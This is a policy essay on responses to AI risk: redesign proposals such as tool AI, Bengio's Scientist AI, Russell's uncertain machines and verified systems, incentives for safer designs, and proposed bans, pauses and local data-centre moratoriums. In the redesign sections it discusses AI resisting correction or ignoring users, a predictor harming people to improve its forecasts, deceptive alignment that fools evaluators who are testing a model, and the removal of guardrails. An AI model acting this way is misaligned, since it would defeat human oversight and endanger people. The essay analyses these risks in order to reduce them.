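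The cause of the harm also has to be separable from the benefit. Refrigerators can run without chlorine, and electric lights can run without fossil fuels. In AI, this separation seems most achievable for the danger that a system will pursue its own goals, because customers usually want help with a task, not an agent with its own plans. It is much harder for misuse, because the ability to find a flaw in a bank's software is useful to both the bank and a thief. Developers can restrict who uses the model, but removing the ability would also remove the benefit. The analogy with CFCs therefore fits loss of control better than it fits cyberattacks or weapons.

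Environmental regulators can also detect cheating from outside. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of a banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. Monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan helped them trace much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after the Chinese authorities acted. Air sampling cannot detect the training of a prohibited AI model. Large data centres are visible and use a lot of electricity, but finding one does not show what it is computing. Restricting the supply of advanced chips may partly serve the same purpose as the protocol's trade measures, because only a few companies make the chips and a treaty's members could refuse to sell them to countries outside it.

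Ozone policy was slow even though nearly every condition favoured it. Governments took 13 years to agree on a treaty after Molina and Rowland's warning, and scientists expect the ozone layer over Antarctica to recover only in the second half of this century. People could tolerate that delay because the damage built up gradually and the atmosphere can repair it. AI developers replace their leading models within months, so a safer design that took 13 years to reach the market would have to compete with systems far more capable than today's.

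## Proposals to redesign AI

Researchers have proposed several alternatives to current frontier AI. Anthony Aguirre would keep AI systems as tools by never combining certain properties in one system. Yoshua Bengio wants to train systems that predict without pursuing goals. Stuart Russell wants machines that remain unsure what people want. Another group wants mathematical proof that a system will not cause particular kinds of harm.

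Anyone choosing among these designs needs to know whether each one removes the cause of the harm or only limits it, and how much less useful it makes the system. They also need to know whether an outsider can check that a system uses the design, and how easily someone could turn a safe system into a dangerous one.

### Tool AI

Aguirre is a physicist and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a pause. *Engineering the future*, a chapter of his 2025 essay *Keep The Future Human*, locates the danger in the combination of autonomy, generality and high capability. A program that bids in auctions is autonomous but neither general nor very capable. AlphaGo, which beat the best human players, is extremely capable but only at Go. Aguirre thinks systems with two of the properties need careful management, and that nobody should build one with all three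 until it can be done safely.

Aguirre's proposal would still allow a general system that answers difficult questions without acting on them, or a narrow one that outperforms every human expert. Developers could also combine AI components and ordinary software into a larger system that people can follow and control. For systems that act by themselves, Aguirre wants a guarantee, meaning a numerical probability of failure and a good reason to believe it.

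Users would lose some speed. Medical researchers would have powerful tools but not large numbers of digital scientists, and Aguirre accepts that cures would take longer. He argues that humanity can always build the stronger systems later, which assumes that nobody builds them in the meantime. Tools could still help people make weapons, impersonate others, manipulate users or replace workers. Aguirre thinks these problems are probably manageable, at least while tools stay about as powerful as the best systems of 2025.

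Tool AI needs no scientific breakthrough, since many existing products qualify. Aguirre wrote in 2025 that most AI systems left important decisions to people, but developers of frontier models now sell general models as agents that work for long periods with little supervision. If governments required tool AI, they would have to take away products that customers already use.

The boundary is also easy to cross, because autonomy depends largely on the software around a model. A programmer can connect a question-answering model to a short program that carries out its suggestions, returns the results and prompts it for the next step. Aguirre would therefore also cap computation to limit models' capability. He would restrict the publication of powerful models' weights as well, because users can remove the safeguards from a model they download.

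### Scientist AI

Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks the danger comes from how developers train models. Pre-training teaches a model to imitate people, who want to survive and sometimes deceive. Post-training then rewards it for answers that people like. Either stage can give the model goals that nobody chose. In the 2025 paper *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, he and his colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that tries to understand the world but not to change it. That June he founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to build one.

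Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe the design in three stages:

1. Software relabels the training data. If a web page says the Earth is flat, the data record only that someone made this claim, with the source and date. Proven theorems, the outputs of computer programs and direct measurements count as facts.
2. A neural network, the Predictor, learns to estimate the probability that a statement is true, given other statements. A component called the Explainer suggests unobserved facts that might account for what people wrote. One suggestion must always be that the claim is true, so the Predictor has to judge how likely that is.
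3. When a user asks a question, surrounding software also asks the Predictor how likely the answer is to cause harm. If answering would raise the odds of harm by more than a set amount, the software withholds the answer.

A thousand pages claiming that the Earth is flat should not lead such a system to conclude that it is, because a shared mistake explains the pages better than a flat Earth does. An ordinary language model may also reject the claim, but its training rewards it for predicting what people write or prefer to read, which is a less direct way to arrive at the truth.

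The main safety rule, "consequence invariance", is that developers may reward the Predictor for explaining a fixed set of data, but never for what happens after people use its predictions. Bengio told the 80,000 Hours podcast that earlier plans for question-answering systems overlooked this. A system rewarded for accurate forecasts over many years could earn more reward by making the world easier to forecast, for instance by killing everyone. It would gain nothing by this if it were rewarded only for explaining existing data.

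Publishing a prediction can change the outcome. If voters trust an AI enough, it could make either candidate win an election by predicting that candidate's victory. The software therefore uses the Predictor to estimate what would happen if a particular answer were published. If several answers would come true, the software chooses among them using written rules that people can inspect.

The formal argument gives an upper limit on the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

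probability ≤ C × R

R is the highest possible share of dangerous Predictors among all those that training might produce with a similar score, assuming training favours none of them. C is the most that training could multiply this share. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the probability of training producing a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because serious harm would usually require many false reassurances that fit together. They expect C to be small because nothing in the training rewards such a pattern. But they have measured neither number. Someone who thinks that goals emerge as a by-product of skilled prediction is in effect saying that C is large, and the theorem can't be used to refute this because it assumes a limit on C.

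One critic, commenting online on *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, objected that a powerful enough predictor would probably form hypotheses about itself, and that errors in its picture of the world could then have the same effect as persistent goals. Bengio and colleagues reply that a goal-seeking Predictor would have to reveal its goals in its explanations or sustain a pattern of errors that training penalises. They concede that it might hold beliefs it cannot put into words, so nobody could question it about them.

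The proof does not cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or agents that people build on top of the Predictor. The lack of coverage for agents is a serious gap because many customers want them. Bengio says developers could make an agent by asking the Predictor which action would probably achieve the user's goal without causing harm. He is working on extending the guarantee to such agents. He plans to train the part that chooses actions together with the part that checks them, so that the first does not learn to exploit the second's errors.

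LawZero plans to use the Predictor first as a guardrail that blocks harmful actions by other companies' agents. A monitor as capable as the agent would roughly double the computing power needed, though Bengio thinks a specialised monitor could be smaller. In this role, Scientist AI would limit the harm from these agents without redesigning them.

None of this has yet produced a working product. The relabelling stage has a list of requirements but no finished algorithm. LawZero's *Research* page includes experiments on existing open models, including tests of whether they can detect disturbances to their internal activity. Bengio plans to train models with fewer than 10 billion weights from scratch and compare their honesty and ability with those of ordinary models of the same size. He also wants to retrain larger existing models, which is cheaper but loses the mathematical guarantee. Be Giant's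 *How to keep AI in check?* reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

### Machines that are unsure what people want

In his 2019 book Human Compatible, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, proposes building machines that try to satisfy human preferences, begin uncertain what those preferences are, and treat people's choices as evidence about them. He thinks the usual practice of giving a machine a fixed objective is mistaken, because if designers leave out something people care about, a capable machine may sacrifice it.

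This uncertainty gives the machine a reason to let people switch it off. Suppose an assistant calculates a 70% chance that an action would be worth 10 to its user and a 30% chance that it would cause 20 of harm. Going ahead is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 on average. Letting the user decide is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7, because a user who knows what she wants will allow the action if it is good and stop it if it is harmful. The gain of 6 is a form of option value that comes from the user's knowledge.

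The gain from asking shrinks as the assistant becomes more confident. If it is 99% sure that the action is good, going ahead is worth 9.7 and asking is worth 9.9. But if the user makes the wrong decision more than about 2% of the time, going ahead is worth more than asking, and the assistant has a reason to ignore her. Ryan Carey showed in 2018 that a machine with mistaken assumptions about people's preferences may also resist correction. Russell's design removes the fixed objective, but it still depends on the machine being uncertain about the right things.

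Researchers have tested the idea mainly in simulations. In 2025 a team that included Russell described an assistant that helped people build houses in Minecraft without being told what they were planning. Frontier models also learn from people's judgements during post-training, but developers commonly turn those judgements into a single score and train the model to maximise it. This discards most of the uncertainty Russell wants to keep.

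The design could make a better product, since people like assistants that notice what they want. But its frequent questions would annoy customers who hope to hand over a task completely. It also doesn't settle whose preferences count when people disagree, and a machine that served only its owner could faithfully help a criminal.

### Systems with proofs of safety

Bengio and Russell also helped set out a framework for "guaranteed safe" AI in 2024, as did Alessandro Abate, now the chief scientific adviser to the EU's AI Office. Under this framework, engineers write a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world and a precise specification of what counts as safe. A verifier then proves that the system will meet the specification in that model, or calculates a limit on the probability that it won't. ARIA, the British research agency, has committed £59 million to a programme based on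 this approach.

Proof is the best answer to the problem of outside verification. A small, well-understood program can check a proof line by line, even if an AI system that nobody understands wrote it. A regulator would not need to trust the developer or know how the system works.

Engineers have proved useful properties of fairly small systems. In 2009 a team in Australia finished proving that seL4, the core of an operating system, behaved as specified. It had about 8,700 lines of code, and the proof took some 20 person-years. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved properties of neural networks, each with only 300 units, that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. AI models have since become very good at writing proofs, so a system's size should be less of an obstacle in future.

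Specifying what to prove is harder. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the dominant approach to safe design needs a formula that returns 1 when harm occurs and 0 otherwise, and that nobody can write one for matters involving people and society. A proof can show that software contains no flaw of a certain type, or that a controller keeps a power grid's voltage within limits, but proving that a chatbot will never mislead a patient would require a mathematical definition of "mislead". The proof also relies on a model of the world, and if that model is wrong, a system that was proved safe could still cause harm.

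Keep The Future Human suggests starting with proofs about short programs and simple properties, such as a person's ability to shut a system down. Only the controls around an AI system would need proofs, so the system would keep most of its usefulness. This approach would limit the harm without removing its cause.

### Checking a design and undoing it

| Design | Effect on the cause of harm | Usefulness lost | Outside verification | How someone could undo it |
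|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool AI | Avoids a dangerous combination of properties | Much autonomous work | Feasible for computation, difficult for autonomy | Connect a capable model to software that acts on its answers |
| Scientist AI | Meant to prevent unchosen goals, but untested | Independent action, unless the agent version works | Requires records of the whole training process | Remove the guardrail or retrain with rewards |
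| Uncertain machines | Remove fixed objectives, if the uncertainty is accurate | Time spent answering questions | Difficult, because a model can imitate caution | Retrain with a fixed objective |
| Proven systems | Rule out only the specified harms | Most open-ended tasks, if everything needs a proof | Good, if inspectors can see the specification and the proof | Run the AI without the verified controls |

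Scientist AI would be especially hard to inspect because its guarantee depends on how it was developed. Suppose a developer trained ten versions, tried them on customers and kept the one that produced the best results. This ordinary commercial practice would break consequence invariance, because the developer would have chosen a Predictor for its effects on the world. An inspector who saw only the finished model might find no trace of this, so the regulator would need reliable records of the data, the training objective and every decision about which version to keep.

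Software is also easier than a refrigerator to convert back to an unsafe design, which is a particular danger when a model's weights can be downloaded. Bengio acknowledges that somebody who wanted AI to replace humanity could remove the guardrail or tell the system to "fend for yourself". He therefore wants international agreements as well as better designs. A safer design makes accidents less likely for developers who want to avoid them, but governments would still need rules for everyone else.

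### Whether buyers would choose the safer product

A safer technology may be slightly less competitive at first. Supporters of redesign want policy to offset this disadvantage, as subsidies did for early solar panels, until the safer technology can displace its rival.

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives the classic reason to expect proposals to build tool AIs instead of agents to fail. Agents are worth more to customers because they finish work instead of giving advice. They should also become more intelligent, since they can choose what data to collect, how long to think and which outside software to use. A world that relied on tools would therefore be unstable, because anyone could gain an advantage by building an agent.

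The commercial half of the argument has held up well, since the leading companies have turned to agents. Bengio disputes the other half, saying that a good predictor can calculate which experiment would be most informative and can learn from records of what other agents did. He expects Scientist AI to be more capable than current models because it would have to reason in steps that it can check against one another. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) likewise denies any trade-off between accuracy and safety. Even if this is true, an accurate predictor may sell poorly against agents that carry out tasks for customers, such as doing their accounts.

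In an interview, Rob Wiblin asked Bengio why companies were not already investing in a design that would give them better products. Bengio replied that he had not yet published the mathematics, and that fierce competition kept companies focused only on small changes to their current methods. This explanation is plausible, but only a direct comparison of the designs can show whether companies are missing anything. Wiblin suggested that a company losing the current race might have the most reason to gamble on a different design. Such a company would be in much the same position as DuPont was with CFCs.

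Critics also doubt that Scientist AI will arrive in time, according to Wiblin's summary of the interview. Bengio expects a full-scale model to cost billions of dollars, and LawZero had raised only about $35 million from philanthropy by April 2026.

Many safety researchers prefer to improve existing models for a related reason. In Wiblin's illustration, fixing the worst faults of current AI might cut the risk of disaster from 50% to 10%, while a much better design might remove the last 10%. The fixes would then reduce the risk four times as much as the new design. Bengio answers that society can afford both, and that relying on one approach would be foolish when nobody knows which will work. His answer is persuasive as long as the new design costs a small fraction of what companies spend on existing models.

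### Rewarding safer designs

Public funding has begun to improve LawZero's chances. In September 2026, Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million to it (LawZero, 2026). LawZero will use the money to hire researchers, open an office in Berlin and obtain dedicated computing power in Canada, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026). Aguirre wants the United States to go further with an "Apollo project" that would fund security features on chips, methods of proof and software that engineers can verify.

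In *Catalytic Regulation* (2026), Yonathan Arbel, a law professor at the University of Alabama, proposes a wider set of rewards. He argues that rewards are easier to pass than prohibitions while American politicians are worried about competition with China. His model is Volvo, which introduced the three-point seat belt in 1959, let other carmakers use it and built a reputation for safety. Ford had offered seat belts for $9 in 1956 and gained no advantage over Chevrolet. Volvo's success is encouraging, but its example did not make seat belts universal, and American law required them in new cars in 1968.

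One of Arbel's proposals is a tax credit for safety research, modelled on the credit that encouraged drug companies to study rare diseases. Leading AI companies have plenty of money, so the credit is meant to influence what they spend it on. Arbel says OpenAI promised a safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured, but gave it only 1% to 2%.

Product development relabelled as safety research would be hard to detect, since many safety benchmarks improve simply because models become more capable. Arbel proposes audits and thinks it would be irrational for companies to risk their reputations on elaborate schemes to divert modest subsidies. But a company could benefit without such a scheme by claiming the credit for work it would have done anyway. The drug credit is easier to police because American law generally defines a rare disease as one that affects fewer than 200,000 people in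 the United States.

Arbel would also give customers a tax credit, perhaps 10%, for using certified AI services. Foreign developers would then have a reason to meet American standards, as appliance makers did when the United States subsidised energy-efficient products. But the certificate would have to cover properties such as resistance to deceptive alignment, where a model behaves well only as a means to a hidden goal. Evaluators cannot test for this reliably when models recognise that they are being tested. A weak certificate could give dangerous products a price advantage and an official recommendation, so Arbel is too optimistic when he says the rewards have little downside.

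Government purchasing could help a new design while few private customers want it. Arbel suggests giving developers with good safety records priority for federal contracts, faster security clearances and access to government data for safety research. A government could also promise in advance to buy a monitor that met stated requirements, much as the United States supported Covid-19 vaccines. Developers could decide whether to meet the requirements with Scientist AI or something else.

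Arbel would have developers license patented safety methods to competitors at modest rates, so that inventors earn something and the methods still spread. He also proposes a presidential medal for safety research, and notes that workplaces in an American safety recognition scheme have injury rates about 50% below their industries' averages. Safer workplaces are more likely to apply, so the scheme probably accounts for only part of the difference.

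Liability works by making dangerous products more expensive. Arbel expects that safety methods companies adopt for a reward will become evidence of "reasonable care", the standard in negligence law. Courts sometimes demand more than an industry's usual practice. In *T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though few tug owners supplied radios. Similarly, if someone demonstrated a practical and safer kind of AI, an injured person could ask why the developer had not used it. Until then, liability mainly encourages improvements to existing models.

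These instruments require different kinds of technical capacity:

| Instrument | What officials or courts must be able to do |
|---|---|
| Research grants | Judge proposals, and stop paying for projects that fail |
| Tax credits for research | Audit whether the work improves safety or only the product |
| Tax credits for buyers | Certify models, and test them again after significant changes |
| Procurement | Write precise requirements and test what the government buys |
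| Patent licensing | Set fair rates and settle disputes over who invented what |
| Liability | Obtain the developer's records and assess expert testimony about alternatives |
| Medals and prizes | Recognise an important advance after researchers have made it |

Research grants are the easiest place to start, because a government can fund several designs without knowing which is best, and a failed project wastes money without putting a dangerous system on the market. Certification is harder because the American centre for testing AI would need many more staff to certify each major model and recheck it after every update.

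## Proposals to halt or reject AI

Redesign helps only if somebody can build a safer kind of AI before the present kind does serious harm. People who doubt that this can be done in time want governments to halt the most advanced development, either permanently or until certain conditions are met. Some communities want only to keep data centres out of their area. Others would reject AI even if it worked as intended, because they object to what institutions use it for.

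### Pausing until a condition holds

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement on superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and other signatories called for a prohibition on developing it, "not lifted before there is broad scientific consensus" that this can be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The proposed prohibition is a pause rather than a permanent ban, because the statement sets conditions for lifting it. The findings of the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) repeat the statement's wording.

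The signatories want developers to bear the burden of proof, as drug companies already do under American law. A pause would delay the benefits of superintelligence if developers are right that it will be safe, but without one, there may be no chance to correct the mistake if they are wrong.

A halt until experts agree could last a very long time. The statement does not specify who would judge whether a consensus exists, and contributors to the first International AI Safety Report could not agree even on how fast AI would advance. Supporters can fairly reply that nobody should build superintelligence while most experts still doubt that people can control it.

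The moratorium bill, which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in March 2026, would stop companies building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress had passed laws that met a long list of conditions. The federal government would have to approve AI products before release. Policies would have to prevent AI from displacing workers and share the industry's wealth with the public. New data centres could not raise electricity bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies. They would have to create union jobs, and nearby communities would have the power to reject them. One of the laws would also have to explicitly end the moratorium.

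This pause might be no easier to end than a ban, because Congress would have to pass a new law in either case. A later Congress could also lift the moratorium even if the conditions had not been met. The conditions could still be useful in bargaining, since companies that wanted to build again would have a reason to support safeguards they now oppose. But preventing job losses is such an ambitious condition that they might lobby for repeal instead.

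*Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026) calls the bill a pause in AI development, which overstates its effect. Existing data centres would keep running, and companies could use them to train new models with better methods. The moratorium would slow the growth of the industry's computing power and favour companies that had already built a lot of it.

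### Banning superintelligence

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill would permanently prohibit AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, as well as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

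The bill would also immediately pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would have to submit their plans before development and get approval before releasing a system to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

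Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary from before the bill's introduction, compares this with the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means the government dissolves the firm.

Supporters of a permanent ban argue that no benefit justifies building something that could permanently take control away from people, and that companies racing one another will not stop by themselves. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* notes that Meta said it would "stop development", and OpenAI that it would "halt further development", if a system went beyond what they could operate safely. Anthropic made a similar commitment in 2023. These companies have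 accepted that a lack of control can justify stopping, but their policies let each company judge for itself whether it has reached that point.

Some employees of AI companies agree with the bill's sponsors. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who said that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". The same report describes the bill as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

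Sanders has justified a halt by pointing to gaps in both lawmakers' and developers' understanding of AI. In March he said that Congress was "way behind where it should be" in understanding AI and its impacts, and his office said the moratorium would give democracy a chance to catch up. In September he argued that developers do not fully understand the technology, as their leaders publicly admit. But the September pause would end once a department had staff and rules, which would give the government technical capacity but might leave developers understanding their models no better than before. Only the 2025 statement makes the length of the halt depend on the science.

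Either kind of ignorance justifies a halt only if the harm could be severe and hard to reverse, as in the economic models of delay.

### Blocking data centres locally

Local campaigns against data centres have had much more success than either federal bill. By March 2026 more than 100 American communities had adopted moratoriums, according to Sanders's office. On 3 November voters in 10 states decided on 41 local measures to restrict construction, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (November 2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (November 2026).

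Opponents of data centres mostly complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution. Their argument is strong and doesn't depend on any view about superintelligence. A town that hosts a data centre bears many of the burdens, while most of the benefits go to customers and shareholders elsewhere, so the town should be able to refuse it. Voters can judge this without knowing how a neural network works, as long as they know how much water the site will use and who will pay for new power lines.

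The results are weak evidence that voters want to halt AI, because someone who uses a chatbot every day may still not want a data centre nearby. Local limits also do little to slow AI while developers can build in another county, though together they could slow it significantly if most suitable places refused data centres.

### Refusing to adopt AI

Dan McQuillan, who teaches at Goldsmiths, University of London, objects to AI's purpose more than to its dangers. In *Deep Learning and Human Disposability* (2022), he argues that governments adopt AI to ration services they have chosen not to fund. AI sorts people on either side of a statistical line, which suits an official who has to decide which claimants deserve help. The decision then looks technical, and nobody debates whether the service should have had more money.

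One of McQuillan's examples is NarxCare, an American system that scores patients' risk of misusing opioids. Vets prescribe opioids for sick dogs in the owner's name, so the system could count a pet's medicine as its owner's. It also treated past sexual abuse as a predictor of addiction. Hospitals and doctors denied painkillers to people with serious conditions. The designers could correct the error about pets with better data, but McQuillan objects that even an accurate score would identify people with complex needs and then help to exclude them.

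His alternative is "decomputing". *Abolish AI!!*, Utrata's notes to a podcast interview with him, describes this as communities resisting the adoption of AI and building "communities of care" instead. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna reach a similar position in their 2025 book *The AI Con*. They regard "AI" as a marketing term for a collection of unrelated technologies. They want people to ask what a particular system automates and who benefits, and to feel free to refuse it.

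Refusal can be collective and practical. American film and television writers went on strike for 148 days in 2023, partly over AI, and won a contract under which studios cannot require them to use it. *Resisting, Refusing, Reclaiming, Reimagining* (2025) collects examples of people defying the idea that AI's spread is inevitable, and argues that this idea makes people underestimate how much choice they have.

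Many people who reject AI distrust even well-informed regulation because it can make a harmful practice look acceptable. Ethan Zuckerman, who studies technology and society, illustrates this with prison design in Prospect's *Want to stop harmful tech?* (2023). The architect Raphael Sperry began campaigning in 2003 against designing spaces for execution and prolonged solitary confinement. Critics replied that humane architects should design these rooms, since otherwise someone less humane would. Sperry argued that good design was secondary when the people inside should not be there. In 2020 the American Institute of Architects banned its members from designing such spaces.

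Zuckerman applies the same reasoning to facial recognition. If a regulator required developers to make the software equally accurate for every race, fewer innocent people would be arrested. But police could then use it more widely, with an official assurance that it was fair, and poor neighbourhoods would still be under the most surveillance. The better the regulator understood the software, the more convincing the assurance would be.

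Researchers who refuse to build an AI system can still do technical work. Chelsea Barabas, then a doctoral student at MIT, was on a team that hoped to improve the algorithms that advise judges on whether to release defendants before trial. Community organisers persuaded her that better algorithms would help to maintain an unjust system. The team instead used much the same skills to model the judges, and built a tool that estimated the risk that a judge would unlawfully deprive someone of liberty.

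The argument is most convincing where the purpose itself is wrong, as with torture. It is less convincing for a general-purpose model, which has no single purpose to reject. The same methods that exclude benefit claimants could also find people who are entitled to a benefit but have never claimed it. McQuillan was writing a few months before ChatGPT's release, and most of his examples are systems that score or classify people, so they have little bearing on uses such as translating a letter.

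Refusers and supporters of a pause are uneasy allies. Zuckerman suspects that some warnings of extinction are marketing, because they make the product sound powerful, and he thinks they distract from the harm AI already does to vulnerable people. Marketing may explain why some executives give these warnings, but it is a poor explanation for why employees endorse a ban that could close the companies they work for.

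### Which current models the ban would cover

Under the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, somebody would have to decide which systems count as superintelligence. The definition Stan reports refers to human performance but doesn't specify which humans a system has to beat. The leading models of 2026 write code and prove theorems better than most people, and they may already outperform an average adult in most testable domains. They are much less likely to qualify if they have to beat the best specialist in every field. Sanders seems to intend this stricter comparison. In Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), he describes superintelligence as a mind "smarter than any human" that can operate independently, beyond people's control.

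A small change in the bill's wording could greatly affect which systems it covers. The sponsors' earlier summary covered systems that "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so, but the introduced version requires a system to exceed human performance. OpenAI released its Astra model on the day the sponsors announced the bill, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said Astra could be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that equals human reasoning. If he was right, the summary's definition would have covered a commercial product on the day of its release.

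The second definition is even harder to apply because nobody can safely test whether a system could destroy humanity. Evaluators would have to infer that ability from lesser ones, such as hacking or designing a virus.

The bill's widest provision would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) explains that these are characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. The others include the ability to help people design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions.

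Reason, a libertarian magazine, claims that this would outlaw the AI that leading companies develop today. The evidence on the first trait supports the claim:

- METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research.
- Anthropic's safety policy has its own threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". The company must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the cause must plausibly be AI. Anthropic said it might reach this threshold imminently. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks it already has. She works at METR but did not take part in its investigation.
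- AI systems completed 26% of Anthropic's research and development work in August 2026 with only high-level supervision, by the company's own account, according to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*.

People can argue about whether a doubling is "great", but the bill would also cover a system that can automate research. When the sponsors announced it, they said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". On a plain reading, Reason is right about frontier models. Its headline is too broad if it means AI in general, because a spam filter or a program that reads X-rays has none of these traits. The trait of deceiving people might apply to much less capable systems, since even a modest chatbot can write a convincing lie if asked.

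The claim about criminal penalties is also mostly fair. Reason notes that the penalties apply to reckless as well as intentional violations. A developer that had published figures on how much research its models do could hardly say it was unaware of the risk. The words "possess" and "fund" might extend the law to a business that had downloaded a model, or to an investor.

Reason also objects that the bill bans systems for what they could do, not for harm they have done. Legislators often ban things on this basis. In the United States, it is a crime to possess the smallpox virus without authority, even if nobody catches it. But a laboratory can identify smallpox from its genes, and no comparable test exists for a characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence.

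The precursor rule could also turn the bill's pause into a permanent ban for some models, since a developer that waited for its charter might find that its model had a prohibited trait. The sponsors' summary says the new agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, but removing a model's ability to do AI research would probably damage its ability to write other software.

In November Casar proposed a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds better AI. It would drop the existing bill's vaguer traits and keep the one that current models most clearly have. The existing bill uses the term once, without defining it. A narrower bill would have to distinguish a model that builds its successor from one that helps an engineer fix a bug in the training code, and at Anthropic the two are becoming harder to separate.

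### The expertise that a halt requires

It is tempting to think that a government which stops AI does not need to understand it. This is truer of some proposals than others:

| Proposal | What would stop | What officials would have to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence statement | Development of superintelligence | Whether scientists agree that it is safe, and whether the public supports it |
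| Data centre moratorium | Building and upgrading AI data centres | A site's power and cooling, or whether it runs AI "at scale" |
| Pause in the September bill | Work on systems above 10²⁵ training operations | How much computation a developer used |
| Ban in the September bill | Superintelligence and systems with a precursor trait | What a system can do, even if only its developer uses it |
| Local limits | Particular building projects | Effects on water, electricity and air |

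Of the federal proposals, the moratorium bill has the most concrete test for which sites it covers. It applies to any site with a capacity above 20 megawatts that either can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack of servers or cools its hardware with liquid. An inspector could check this with building plans and an electricity meter. The energy secretary could issue subpoenas and inspect sites.

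The physical test alone would miss much. A site just under 20 megawatts could power about 14,000 of Nvidia's 2022 H100 chips if each needed 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of power for servers and cooling. At 40% of their theoretical speed, the chips would perform about 5.6 × 10¹⁸ operations a second and reach 10²⁵ operations in three weeks. The bill therefore also covers any site that develops or runs AI models "at scale", whatever its size. It does not define "at scale", so someone who understands AI would have to decide which sites qualify.

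The September ban needs much more expertise. METR's staff spent months investigating how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, with unusually deep access to the company. A department enforcing the ban would have to do similar work at every leading developer, including on models that no outsider had used. The sponsors seem to recognise this, since their bill would create a new department, advised by a board of experts, to monitor frontier systems at every stage. Their pause would end only when the department was fully staffed, and Britain, the EU and the United States have all found such staff hard to recruit.

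A government that might want to stop AI later has to prepare now. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarises a paper from RAND, an American research organisation, which recommends that the United States keep its options open because nobody knows how AI will develop. The preparations it recommends include developing technology to verify international agreements, building expertise in regulation, and finding out where computing power is located. Without that last piece of information, a president who decided to halt AI in an emergency might not know which data centres to close.

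A school or a union can refuse a product without inspecting it, but it still needs evidence about what the system does to people. Zuckerman relies on Virginia Eubanks, whose book Automating Inequality examined three systems that American public authorities used. Through careful reporting rather than computer science, she found that a program for matching homeless people to housing in Los Angeles encouraged them to document their drug use, and that the police could easily obtain the records.

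### Lost benefits and foreign rivals

Critics of a halt stress what people would lose. Reason's *AI relies on data centers* (2026) argues that AI companies earn money by selling services worth more to customers than they cost, so ordinary people gain along with the owners. This is a good reply to the idea that only billionaires benefit, but it does not address harm to the people a halt is mainly supposed to protect, who are neither buyers nor sellers, such as the victims of a cyberattack.

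Casar said the September bill would not pause all AI, and that he was excited about medical breakthroughs. Narrow medical systems could continue, but researchers who use frontier models would lose access to newer ones, and perhaps to existing ones under the precursor rule. As with Germany's nuclear exit, the harm from losing access would depend partly on what people used instead.

The loss is also a reason to prefer a pause to a ban. Marcus (2026) says in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* that a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for years, and that the United States needs an AI agency. Although Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, is a long-standing critic of the industry, he thinks a permanent ban by one country goes too far. Supporters of the ban could answer that Congress can repeal any law once the science improves, but repeal is slow, and a ban doesn't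 require anyone to check whether the danger has passed.

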